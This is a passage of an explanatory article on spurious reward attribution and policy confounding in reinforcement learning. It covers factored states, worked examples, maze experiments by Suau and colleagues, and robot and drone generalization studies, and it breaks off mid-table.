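# Spurious reward attribution in reinforcement learning with factored representations

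## What it means to attribute a reward to the wrong feature

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. The environment doesn't explain the number, so the agent has to infer what earned it from what was going on when it was high. Spurious reward attribution occurs when the agent attributes reward to a feature that accompanied it during training but did not help produce it. Such an agent can earn full reward in training and then fail when the feature no longer accompanies reward. An example is a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

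### States, factors and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*.

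Agents care about more than the next reward. The *return* from time t is the sum of all later rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after, and so on. A *value function* gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Many agents learn a value function first and then prefer actions that lead to states of high value.

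In an invented example, a kitchen robot makes tea. It can press the kettle's switch, set out a cup, or pour. It gets a reward of 1 if it pours hot water into a cup and 0 otherwise. If it presses the switch, sets out the cup and then pours, the reward comes with the third action, so with γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The value rises to 0.9 once the water is hot and to 1 once the cup is also out.

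The robot's state is a combination of four yes-or-no variables: whether the water is hot, whether a cup is in place, whether the kettle's lamp is lit, and whether the radio is on. Each of these is a *factor*. A *factored Markov decision process* is a decision problem whose states are combinations of factor values, with rewards and transitions that may each depend on only some of the factors. In the kitchen the dependences look like this:

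- water hot → reward for pouring
- cup in place → reward for pouring
- lamp lit → nothing
- radio on → nothing
- pressing the switch → water hot, lamp lit

The lamp and the radio are *irrelevant variables*, or distractors, because they affect neither the reward nor the factors that the reward depends on. Four yes-or-no factors make 16 states, but the reward for pouring depends on only two of them, so a table of 4 rows describes it completely. With twenty such factors, the table would still have 4 rows if the reward depended on the same two, but an agent that learned the value of each state separately would have to visit 1,048,576 states.

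The factoring that produces this saving also makes it possible to attribute reward to the wrong feature. An agent that keeps a separate entry for every state cannot attribute reward to the lamp, because it does not represent the lamp separately from the whole states in which the lamp is lit. It also has no information about states it has never visited. An agent that learns over factors can make predictions about new combinations, but their accuracy depends on how well it has identified which factors matter.

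### Temporal and structural credit assignment

When the tea robot receives a reward, it has two credit assignment problems to solve. *Temporal* credit assignment divides the reward among earlier actions, such as pressing the switch two steps before. *Structural* credit assignment divides it among parts of the state, such as the heat, the cup, the lamp and the radio, or among parts of the network that evaluates the state. The robot can assign the right amount of credit to pressing the switch and still wrongly attribute the reward to the lamp that the switch lights.

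The two problems were originally posed as one. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) observed that a program makes a vast number of internal decisions before it wins or loses a game of chess, and asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this could work only if the connections being strengthened were largely independent, and that a machine built this way would be weak at solving problems. He preferred to break the task into subgoals and reward progress on each.

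Minsky's cautionary example was a machine by Friedberg that tried to write programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. When a randomly generated program gave the right answer, the machine made each of the program's instructions more likely to appear in the same place again, including any that had done nothing useful. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the way it assigned credit. He argued that a program works because of groups of instructions, such as subroutines, so rewarding instructions one at a time should not be expected to work well.

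The same article describes something even closer to spurious reward attribution. Minsky sketched a unit that learns which outside signals correlate strongly with reward and then issues its own rewards when those signals appear. Such a unit would let a machine keep learning when its trainer gave no feedback. But he warned that unless the early training problems made those correlations realistic, the machine's values might "drift to a non-adaptive condition", a phrase that fairly describes most of the failures researchers have since produced in experiments.

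Richard Sutton studied the temporal half of the problem in his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results for temporal-difference (TD) methods, which learn from the difference between successive predictions. In its example, a weatherman predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If he gives rain a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises the prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. In a task with rewards, the simplest TD method moves the value of each state towards the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so credit travels back from the reward one step at a time.

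Sutton also distinguished the temporal problem from the structural one. TD methods determine how each prediction in a sequence should change, which is the temporal problem. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, addresses the structural problem of which parts of the network should change to produce those new predictions. Sutton noted that the two methods combine easily. He also contrasted TD methods, which assign credit "based solely on temporal succession", with Holland's older bucket brigade scheme, in which a rule receives credit when it causes other rules to fire.

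So neither TD nor backpropagation, the standard combination, identifies what causes the reward. TD assigns credit based on the order of events, and backpropagation calculates how a change in each weight would alter the prediction error, which is a fact about the network rather than the kettle.

Sutton saw a possible early symptom of this in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. The program scored a position with a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre, and adjusted the weights so that the scores of successive positions agreed. It sometimes got worse during long stretches of play against itself. Samuel got it improving again by resetting its largest weight to zero, which he believed had jolted it out of a local optimum. Sutton suggested that the program may instead have drifted into scores that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning.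 Nobody seems to have settled which explanation is right, but Sutton's illustrates how predictions can agree closely with one another without measuring the right thing.

"Credit assignment" now tends to mean the temporal problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as associating actions with their long-term consequences, a definition that does not mention factors. Spurious reward attribution is mainly a failure of structural credit assignment, though temporal credit assignment can spread the error.

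### Relying on a factor that does not matter, and dropping one that does

Agents go wrong over factors in two different ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the other.

Suppose the tea robot learns to pour only when the water is hot, the cup is in place and the lamp is lit. It has learned both relevant factors, but it also relies on the lamp, which is irrelevant. We call this *false reliance*. It does not affect the robot's performance in training, because the lamp is always lit when the water is hot. But if the bulb burns out, the robot will not pour even when the water is hot and the cup is in place.

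Suppose instead that the robot always boils the water before it sets out the cup. Whenever it sees a cup in place, the water is hot, so it can stop checking the water. We call this *false omission*, where the robot ignores a factor that matters because another factor stands in for it. If somebody else puts out a cup before the water has boiled, the robot pours cold water. Removing every distractor from the kitchen would not prevent this error, because the cup is relevant to the task.

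The two errors can also occur together. A robot that checks the cup and the lamp but not the water has replaced a relevant factor with an irrelevant one. It will therefore fail in both of the ways described above, not pouring hot water when the bulb is dead and pouring cold water if the lamp is lit for some other reason.

False omission causes a further problem when it affects the agent's *state representation*, the information about the state that the agent keeps when it chooses or evaluates. Someone who notices false reliance on the lamp can in principle retrain the robot to ignore it, since the robot still registers the temperature. But if the robot has stopped recording the temperature, its stored experience lacks the information it needs to correct itself. Minsky also anticipated this problem, writing that a learner may store its memories in terms of the properties it has come to regard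 as important, and then has to translate or abandon those records when it finds better properties.

### Conditioning and intervening

The lamp can go with reward every time and still be irrelevant to it, because conditioning on a variable is different from intervening on it. *Conditioning* on a variable X means looking only at the cases in which X happened to have a certain value. *Intervening* on X, written do(X = x), means setting it to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it.

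Suppose the robot pours in every training case, a cup is always in place, and the kettle has been on in half of the cases. The water is hot and the lamp is lit when the kettle has been on, and the water is cold and the lamp is dark in the rest.

- P(reward | lamp lit) = 1, because every case with a lit lamp is a case with hot water.
- P(reward | do(lamp lit)) = 0.5, because wiring the lamp to a battery leaves the water as it was, hot half of the time.

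Darkening the lamp by hand also gives 0.5. The lamp predicts the reward perfectly but has no influence on it. The two are correlated because the switch both heats the water and lights the lamp. A common cause like this is called a *confounder*.

Factors can also be correlated because one causes the other, or because of the agent's own habits, as with the robot that always boils before it sets out the cup. Researchers call the second case policy confounding. What the agent should believe depends on the source of the correlation. If lighting the lamp somehow heated the water, the lamp would be a real source of reward that the agent ought to exploit. But the training cases could look exactly the same, and then the agent could not use them to distinguish the two kitchens.

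Relying on the lamp is reasonable while the conditions of training persist. As long as the kettle works, the lamp is as good a guide as the water, and it may well be better if the thermometer is unreliable. Plenty of sensible behaviour, including human behaviour, relies on signs rather than causes. Relying on the lamp becomes a mistake when something changes the lamp without changing the water, and the agent itself is often responsible for such a change. An agent that takes the lamp for the source of reward will light it without heating the water if it has a way to do so.

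Reinforcement learning is also open to this kind of confusion, even though acting is a form of intervention, because the agent freely sets only its action. Pressing the switch changes the water and the lamp together, so pressing it a thousand times tests the effect of the switch but not the separate effect of the lamp.

### A two-feature example

The following made-up example illustrates everything so far and is small enough to solve by hand.

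A state has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂. The reward equals x₁, and x₂ has no effect on it. Throughout training, however, x₂ = 3x₁. The agent predicts reward with a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and has to learn the weights. In every training state the prediction comes to

w₁x₁ + w₂(3x₁) = (w₁ + 3w₂)x₁

which equals the true reward whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The correct weights (1, 0) satisfy this equation. So do (0.7, 0.1), and (0, 1/3), and every other point on an infinite line.

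Which of them does the agent find? Take the simplest learning rule, the linear one that Sutton uses as his baseline for comparison. After each case it changes the weights by

Δw = α × (reward − prediction) × (x₁, x₂)

where α is a small step size. Let the training case be x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, with α = 0.05, and start both weights at zero. The first prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so the weights move to (0.05, 0.15). The prediction is now 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, the error is 0.5, and the next step leads to (0.075, 0.225). The error halves each time and the weights approach (0.1, 0.3).

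This end point does not depend on the step size, as long as it is small enough for the process to settle. Every update is a multiple of (1, 3), so weights that start from zero always have the form (c, 3c), and the equation becomes 10c = 1. Of all the weights that fit the data, these also have the smallest sum of squares, 0.1, compared with 1 for the correct weights. In a training state with x₁ = 1, the irrelevant feature supplies 0.9 of the predicted reward and the real one supplies 0.1, only because the irrelevant feature has larger values.

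At test time, the link between x₁ and x₂ no longer holds. The agent predicts a reward of 0.1 for a state with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the true reward is 1. It predicts 0.9 for a state with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, where the true reward is 0. Given a choice between these two states, it picks the second and receives no reward.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Error in training | Prediction at (1, 0), true reward 1 | Prediction at (0, 3), true reward 0 | State it chooses |
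|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0), correct |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | (1, 0), correct |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0, 3), wrong |
| (0, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 3), wrong |

The weights (0.1, 0.3) show both kinds of error. The agent relies on x₂ and almost ignores x₁, because x₂ stands in for it. With (0, 1/3), the agent ignores x₁ completely. With (0.7, 0.1), the attribution is partly wrong, but the agent still picks the better of the two test states, as it does with any weights on the line where w₁ is above one half. A good test score can therefore also hide a faulty attribution until the agent faces a harder choice.

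Training reward cannot expose the differences between these predictors because they all give the same answer in every training state, as the second column of the table shows. Agents that choose actions by prediction and break ties the same way will therefore take the same actions, reach the same next states and collect the same rewards. Their learning curves may differ before they reach the line, but their scores are identical once they do. Holding out some training cases does not help, since x₂ = 3x₁ in those as well. Training for longer does not help either, because the error is zero, so the update is zero and the weights do not change.

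Statistical tidiness is no remedy either:

- Penalising large weights, a common precaution, favours the smallest ones that fit, and those are (0.1, 0.3).
- Penalising the sum of their absolute values, which is a common way of getting a predictor to use few features, is worse. It favours (0, 1/3) and discards the feature that matters.
- Rescaling the features so that both vary equally splits the credit evenly. The agent then predicts 0.5 in the state (1, 0), which is better and still wrong.
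- Starting from other weights changes the answer arbitrarily. From (0.5, −0.5) the same rule arrives at (0.7, 0.1).

TD learning spreads the error to earlier states. Sutton points out that the simplest TD rule has the same form as the ordinary rule, with the next prediction in place of the final outcome. If an earlier state leads to (1, 0), the update pulls the earlier state's value towards 0.1 (0.1γ with discounting) until real rewards from (1, 0) correct the weights.

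One informative case would be enough to identify the correct weights. If the agent ever sees x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with a reward of 1, then w₁ must be 1, and the training equation forces w₂ to be 0. An experimenter can produce that case by intervening to set x₂ to 0 while leaving x₁ unchanged. In practice, a learner may need to see the case many times. Suppose that one training case in a hundred is (1, 0) and all the others are (1, 3). Only the correct weights fit every case perfectly, but the weights (0.1, 0.3) remove more than 99% of the initial squared error. Gradient descent removes the remaining error roughly 1,100 times more slowly than it made the first improvement, so someone watching the training curve would probably conclude that learning had finished.

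An agent's choices also affect which cases it sees. *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Tavakoli, 2021) treats exploration (discovering useful experience) and credit assignment (using that experience) as interdependent problems, and the example shows one way they depend on each other. An agent with the weights (0.1, 0.3) expects little from the state (1, 0), so it goes elsewhere whenever another state looks better and avoids the state that would show its estimate is wrong.

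## Grid-world agents misled by their own policy

The tea robot that always boils the water before it sets out a cup creates the correlation that later misleads it, since nothing else in the kitchen links cups to hot water. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this effect *policy confounding*, defined it mathematically and built three small mazes in which it misleads a standard learning algorithm. The agents in these mazes produce the misleading correlation themselves by learning to do the task well, whereas in the game CoinRun, experimenters built it into the training levels. The final version of the paper appeared at the first Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024, where it won an award for scientific understanding.

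### The Frozen T-Maze

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent starts at the left end and sees a signal that is either green or purple. The right end has a green goal and a purple goal, and the agent has to go to the one that matches the signal. The matching goal brings a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1. Every step brings a penalty of 0.1, which encourages a short route. The agent sees its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start, so it has a memory of past observations.

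While the agent is still exploring, it has to remember the signal all the way to the goal, because only the signal indicates which goal gives the reward. Once it has learned the task, it goes up at the start after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows the upper or lower path to the goal. The two paths don't overlap, so after the first move the agent's location reveals the signal, and the agent can drop the signal from its state representation without losing any reward.

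This is false omission, with the agent's location standing in for the signal.

The maze is named for its ice, which appears only in the test. The ice covers the middle of the maze and makes an agent slide from the upper path to the lower one, or from the lower path to the upper one. An agent that saw a green signal can therefore end up where it has previously been only after a purple signal. If it no longer retains the signal, it can't tell that it should head for the green goal. The ice moves the agent by two ordinary steps, so the agent could have walked the same route in the original maze.

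The ice tests what Suau and colleagues call *out-of-trajectory generalization*, the ability to cope with unfamiliar routes through the same environment. They treat it as a special case of *out-of-distribution* generalization, which also covers new rewards, observations and dynamics. They give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee or makes copies. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine and enters the printer room only when somebody wants copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy. The robot might also fail on a wet floor, but that would be a different problem, because it has never trained on one. Suau and colleagues concede that blocking the corridor also changes the environment, but the only purpose of the change is to push the robot onto a route that was always open.

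### Key2Door and Diversion

In Key2Door, the agent walks along a corridor, picks up a key near the beginning and opens a door at the far end. It sees its location but not whether it holds the key, so it has to infer that from where it has been. Every training episode starts in the leftmost cell. An agent that has learned the best route always has the key by the time it reaches the third cell on its way to the door, so from there on it can ignore where it has been. In the test, the agent starts in the second-to-last cell without the key. An agent that has learned to ignore its past heads for the door when it should go back for the key.

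The link between the agent's location and having the key gets stronger as the agent improves. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, measured this in a slightly different Key2Door, where the agent can see whether it has the key and starts two cells from the left-hand end. An agent that moves at random already has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the cell beside the door, so a good part of the correlation comes from the corridor's layout. If the agent picks the best action 70% of the time, the figure rises to 98.2%, and at 90% it is 99.9%.

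The Diversion task doesn't require memory. The agent crosses a maze with two rows and seven columns, and observes eight binary digits, seven for its column and one for its row. The best route runs along the top row, so an agent that follows it always sees the same row digit and can learn to ignore it. In the test, a diversion sign halfway along forces the agent into the bottom row. Its observation still includes the row digit, which shows that policy confounding can occur even when the agent observes everything it needs.

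### Representations that suit only one policy

Dropping a factor gives a smaller representation, which is easier to learn and takes less memory to store but is not always safe to use. Suau's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, mostly studies how to exploit redundant factors to save computation, and covers policy confounding in one chapter.

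Write s for a state, a for an action and R(s, a) for the reward. A state representation Φ keeps some of the factors of s and discards the rest. It is *Markov* if two conditions hold for every state and every action:

- The reward R(s, a) is the same in all states that share the value Φ(s).
- The probabilities of the next value of Φ are also the same in all those states.

A Markov representation is *minimal* if dropping any one of its factors would make it no longer Markov. In the T-Maze, the full state is the whole history of locations, signals and actions, but the first signal and the current location are enough to predict every reward and every move. Both are needed, so they form a minimal representation.

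Suau and colleagues then relax the definition. A representation is *π-Markov* if it meets both conditions in the states that the policy π visits, for the actions that π takes there, even if it fails them elsewhere. It is *π-minimal* if no smaller representation is π-Markov. Under the optimal policy in the T-Maze, location alone is π-minimal from the second time step onwards. An agent that always stands still needs no factors, because its location and reward never change.

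They prove that no policy requires more factors than a minimal representation has, and that some require fewer. A supporting lemma, more informative about training, covers policies that narrow, so that in each state they take only some of the actions they used to take. Such a policy never needs additional factors in the states it still visits, and it may need fewer. Agents usually start by trying every action and end up choosing one per state. They may therefore need fewer factors as they get better at a task, which is why the problem tends to appear late in training.

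### The definition of policy confounding and what follows from it

Policy confounding is a gap between what the agent sees under its own policy and what it would see if something else put it in the same place. A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of gap exists for the probabilities of the next value of Φ. The left-hand side is the reward in those states that π visits and that share the value Φ(s). The right-hand side covers all the states that share this value, whether or not π ever visits them.

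When the representation consists of location alone and the location is the green goal, the reward under the optimal policy is always +1, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. If someone instead puts the agent there regardless of the signal, written do(location = green goal), the reward can be +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour. The average is 0 if the two colours are equally common. The ice has roughly the same effect as this intervention.

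Like the kettle's switch, the signal in the maze can act as a confounder, but only under some policies:

- random actions: signal → which goal pays
- optimal policy: signal → which goal pays, and signal → first move → every later location

An agent that moves at random goes up or down regardless of the signal, so its location doesn't indicate which goal gives the reward. The optimal policy makes the agent's moves depend on the signal, so the signal becomes a common cause of the agent's location and the reward it finds there. Suau and colleagues therefore describe the policy as the confounder.

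Their Theorem 1 states that if a π-Markov representation needs only some of the factors in a minimal representation, then π confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that π does not confound the smaller representation. Then whatever holds for its factors in the states that π visits also holds in every other state with the same factor values, which makes the representation Markov. But it has fewer factors than a minimal Markov representation, which contradicts the definition of "minimal".

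The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since "not confounded" is close to the Markov condition under another name. It is still useful because it shows that if an agent leaves out a factor it doesn't need on its narrow route, its picture of the task must be wrong about some state it doesn't visit. The theorem does not show that a learning algorithm will drop the factor, or that the agent will ever reach a state where this matters. An agent that never leaves its route can keep the error indefinitely without harm, and may even benefit from it if memory or computing power is scarce.

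Besides dropping factors, a π-minimal representation may include *superfluous* factors, which appear in no minimal representation (Proposition 2). In the example, a maze called Watch the Time, the agent has to get from a start cell to a goal worth +1 while avoiding pink cells that carry a penalty of 0.1 each. It sees its location and the number of steps so far. The step count doesn't affect the rewards, but if the start is fixed and the agent always makes the same moves, the count reveals the agent's location, so the agent can choose every action from the count alone.

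Such an agent makes both errors from the previous section. It relies on an irrelevant clock and omits the relevant variable, its location. If something holds it in place for one step, it will make each later move one cell too early and may well turn into the pink cells.

Suau and colleagues trained no agents on Watch the Time, but the idea came from agents that others had trained. In 2020, Xingyou Song and colleagues used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output, and found agents that chose their actions based on the game timer or clouds in the background. In 2018, Marlos Machado and colleagues pointed out that the Atari games in a popular test suite always started the same way and responded identically to the same moves, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Both groups offered their own explanations,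 but under the theory of policy confounding, the timer, the clouds and the action sequence are all variables that track the agent's progress as long as its policy doesn't change.

### How the habit forms during training

To test whether agents drop the factors that they can drop in theory, Suau and colleagues trained two algorithms on all three mazes, with ten random seeds each. Both use neural networks, which can learn to ignore an input. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an *on-policy* method, so it learns only from recent experience gathered with its current policy. DQN (deep Q-network) is *off-policy* and learns from a replay buffer, which stores experience gathered with earlier versions of its policy. At regular intervals during training, they tested the agents in both the original and the altered mazes.

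In every maze, PPO's return in the altered version first rose along with its return in the original, then fell as the agent settled on one route. PPO had found a policy that could cope with the ice, but lost it with further training. This loss was not visible in the training return alone.

A fall in return does not prove that the agent has dropped the signal, so Suau and colleagues also looked at the network directly. They gave the T-Maze policy network the ten most recent observations, then gave it the same observations with the colour of the signal switched, and measured how far the action probabilities changed. (The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.)

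Before training, the switch made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps it had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, near the end of the route, where the agent has to choose a goal. This effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000. Over the same period, the signal became increasingly important in the starting cell. An agent that goes straight to a goal gets there in eight moves, so the signal was still among the ten observations the network received, but the network had unlearned its use at the end of the maze.

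This is the most convincing evidence in the paper because it shows the false omission itself, not just a bad score. The suggested mechanism is forgetting. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned from old data after training long enough on new data, and by the end of training the new data contains only two routes.

DQN, by contrast, performed optimally in both versions of each maze long after its policy had converged, using a buffer of 100,000 experiences. PPO and DQN differ in many ways besides whether they learn off-policy, so this result doesn't show that off-policy learning cures the problem. Suau has since argued that PPO's failure is due in large part to how most implementations rescale the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average.

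### Larger buffers, more exploration and added noise

A comparison within DQN is easier to interpret because only the buffer size changed. When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN's return in the icy T-Maze also declined. Buffer size affected the results in the other two mazes too.

Buffer size matters because a replay buffer discards its oldest experience first. DQN started with entirely random actions and reduced their share to zero over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 had therefore discarded the last of that exploration by step 30,000, and from then on contained little except the routes the agent usually took. A buffer of 100,000 keeps some of it until step 120,000, so it may only postpone the problem. If the DQN runs lasted about as long as the 100,000 steps over which the experimenters followed the PPO network, the large buffer never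 discarded anything, and the test could not show what happens once that exploration is gone.

Continued exploration avoids this weakness because it keeps supplying new examples. When Suau and colleagues let DQN with the small buffer keep choosing a random action 10% of the time, instead of ending exploration, it again coped with the ice. They could not set PPO's exploration rate as easily, so they added noise to the environment and replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. PPO's return in the icy maze then no longer fell after it found the best policy. Added randomness also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

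The difference between the mazes probably lies in how many random moves it takes to break the correlation. In the T-Maze, one is enough. If the random actions are spread evenly over four directions, the noise sends the agent up the wrong path at the start of about one episode in twenty (0.2 × 1/4), and the agent then has to use the signal to recover. In Key2Door, the agent reaches the door without the key only if it makes a series of wrong moves. With two actions to choose from, replacing 20% of them at random still leaves the agent making the best move 90% of the time. At that rate, in Suau's later version of the maze, it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the cell by the door. Breaking that correlation with noise alone would take much more noise.

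But more noise can change which policy is best, as when a walker in high winds should stay further from the edge of a cliff. And an agent that controls real machinery may not be allowed to experiment freely.

The failure in Key2Door suggests that it matters when in an episode the randomness occurs. *Explore-Go* (2024) starts each training episode with a phase of pure exploration, and the agent then has to do the task from wherever it ended up. According to *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), which presents the same method, it can also be combined with on-policy algorithms, which have no large replay buffer. In a corridor like Key2Door's, a long enough exploration phase would sometimes leave the agent near the door without the key, and the agent would then have to learn to go back for it.

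### Evidence from simulated robots and racing drones

Suau and colleagues designed their mazes as teaching examples and made no claim about how often policy confounding occurs in realistic tasks. Suau's 2025 follow-up used the same three mazes and made no such claim either. The evidence of out-of-trajectory failure in much larger tasks comes from researchers who were not testing the theory.

The largest study is slightly older than the theory. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. They then had each agent take over from another mid-run. The first agent had been doing well, so they could assume that a competent controller could carry on from the robot's position. The second agent failed if the robot fell.

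In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of failures when agents continued from states in their own good runs. The second is the percentage when they took over from other agents trained with the same algorithm. SAC and TD3 are off-policy methods with replay buffers.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92 → 38.0 | 0.62 → 60.5 | 3.91 → 81.6 |
| Walker | 0.78 → 26.9 | 0.31 → 36.9 | 0.00 → 70.1 |
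| Hopper | 0.37 → 32.6 | 0.53 → 19.8 | 0.85 → 56.5 |
| Ant | 0.63 → 2.70 | 1.11 → 10.0 | 1.03 → 3.52 |

PPO did worst on three of the four robots, as one would expect if on-policy learning made agents more prone to habits. But replay buffers protected SAC and TD3 much less than they protected DQN in the mazes. The ant is an exception because a robot with four legs rarely falls over.

Lan and colleagues saw that each humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed between agents. An agent that took over from another first had to return the body to its own posture, and often fell in the attempt. Suau and colleagues count this as a simple form of policy confounding. In a deterministic simulator, an agent with a fixed policy always encounters the same postures and can memorise what to do in each.

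I would say that the case is weaker than this makes it sound, were the mazes not there for comparison.

 

In a maze, the agent has already encountered every cell and both signals, and the test changes only how they combine. Another agent's posture, however, may be unlike anything the agent has encountered, and Lan and colleagues found that the states of different agents hardly overlapped. The falls could therefore be due to unfamiliar states alone, even if the agent had not dropped any factor from its representation.

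SAC humanoids predicted an average return of about 590 in their own states. In states taken over from other SAC agents, they predicted about 305 where they later succeeded and about 103 where they later failed. A T-Maze agent that has dropped the signal cannot tell the wrong path from the right one, so its value estimate should stay high as it walks towards the penalty. The humanoids' estimates were lower in the taken-over states, which also suggests that these states were at least partly unfamiliar to them and that they were not just following a false cue.

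Whatever the cause, wider experience helped. Lan and colleagues started training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training, which cut SAC's failure rate by a factor of more than three in most settings. Its ordinary performance did not suffer. The method needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case that is closer to the mazes. Racing drones trained with PPO on a single track completed none of the unseen tracks. In one test, the experimenters added a gate on a drone's existing path, so it didn't have to change course. The drone cleared the gate, became unstable and crashed. In another, a drone turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track because its training track had required that turn.

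Green and colleagues conclude that the drones had in effect memorised one trajectory. They do not use the term policy confounding, but the extra gate resembles an out-of-trajectory test because the best path stays the same. The drone receives the positions of the next two gates. On a single track, these positions also indicate how far round the drone is, much as the clock does in Watch the Time, and an extra gate disrupts that correspondence. But the extra gate also produces combinations of inputs that the drone has never received, so a failure could result from either reliance on a false cue or unfamiliar inputs.

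Training one policy on many tracks raised the success rate on unseen tracks from 0.0% to 69.8%, but its laps were 14.52% slower than those of drones that specialised in one track. On a measure that combines success and speed, the policy scored about half as well when the training tracks had gates in random positions as when the gates lay along smooth curves that a drone could plausibly fly.

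## How the policy-gradient update weakens or strengthens the error

In addition to PPO's narrow data, the weight it gives each sampled action when updating the policy may contribute to its decline in the altered mazes. Suau's *Breaking Habits* argues that using the advantage, a common choice of weight, helps an agent keep using the factors that matter, but that a routine rescaling step in PPO undoes this benefit. The theorem behind the first claim is correct but proves less than it seems to. The experimental result behind the second claim is clear, but the explanation for it is doubtful.

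The main example is the version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it holds the key. The agent's location is a number from 0 to 6, and moving right from location 6 takes it to the door. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without the key, with a penalty of 0.01 for every step. An agent that fails here has learned to ignore an input that it still receives, rather than forgotten whether it has the key.

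### Updates weighted by Q-values and by advantages

A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the parameters of the policy directly, so that actions with high returns become more probable. It follows the gradient

∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) ]

where J is the expected return and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Q(s, a), the *Q-value*, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. REINFORCE, a simple method of this kind, estimates the gradient from sampled episodes. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy.

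Most implementations replace the Q-value with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state. V(s) is an example of a *baseline*, a quantity that depends on the state but not on the action. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the short proof that subtracting a baseline b(s) makes no difference on average. The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so the baseline's total contribution in a state is

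Σ b(s) ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

with both sums over the actions. The usual reason for subtracting it is to make the estimates less noisy. An agent with unlimited samples would learn the same policy from Q-values as from advantages, so any protection against false attribution must come from what happens with finite samples.

### The factor 1 − P

Suau's theorem concerns an agent that estimates value only from a representation Φ(s), so every state with the same representation gets the same estimate. If Φ keeps only the location, V(Φ(s)) averages over visits to that location with and without the key.

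Write p for P(s, a | Φ(s)), the share of those visits in which the agent is in exactly state s and takes action a. Write Q̃ for the average Q-value over all the other state-action pairs with the same Φ. Then

V(Φ(s)) = p Q(s, a) + (1 − p) Q̃

and subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives Theorem 1:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − p Q(s, a) − (1 − p) Q̃ = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃)

The advantage therefore includes a factor that shrinks as a pair becomes more common. Suau concludes that advantages reduce the influence of pairs that are common in the training data and increase the influence of the rare ones that could expose a false correlation.

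The same algebra holds for any weighted average. For example, a pupil's distance from the class average equals their distance from the average of the other pupils, multiplied by one minus the pupil's share of the class. The identity contains no information about causes, and Q − Q̃ can increase or decrease while the other factor shrinks.

The theorem also requires Q(s, a) to reflect the full state, including the factors that Φ drops. This is reasonable if the agent measures Q from the returns it receives. If it instead estimated Q with a network that also left out the key, the two kinds of visit would get the same Q-value and, as Suau notes, the theorem would no longer hold in this form. PPO usually blends real rewards with value estimates, so it lies between these two cases. For a move right from location 6, the blend makes no difference because that move ends the episode and no later value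 enters the estimate.

### The last step before the door

Suau calculated the advantages at location 6 for five policies that differ in how often they choose the best action. The value estimate uses only location. Under every policy, the Q-value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Chance of best action | Has the key at location 6 | Right, with key | Left, with key | Right, no key | Left, no key |
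|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.033 | −0.695 | −0.657 |
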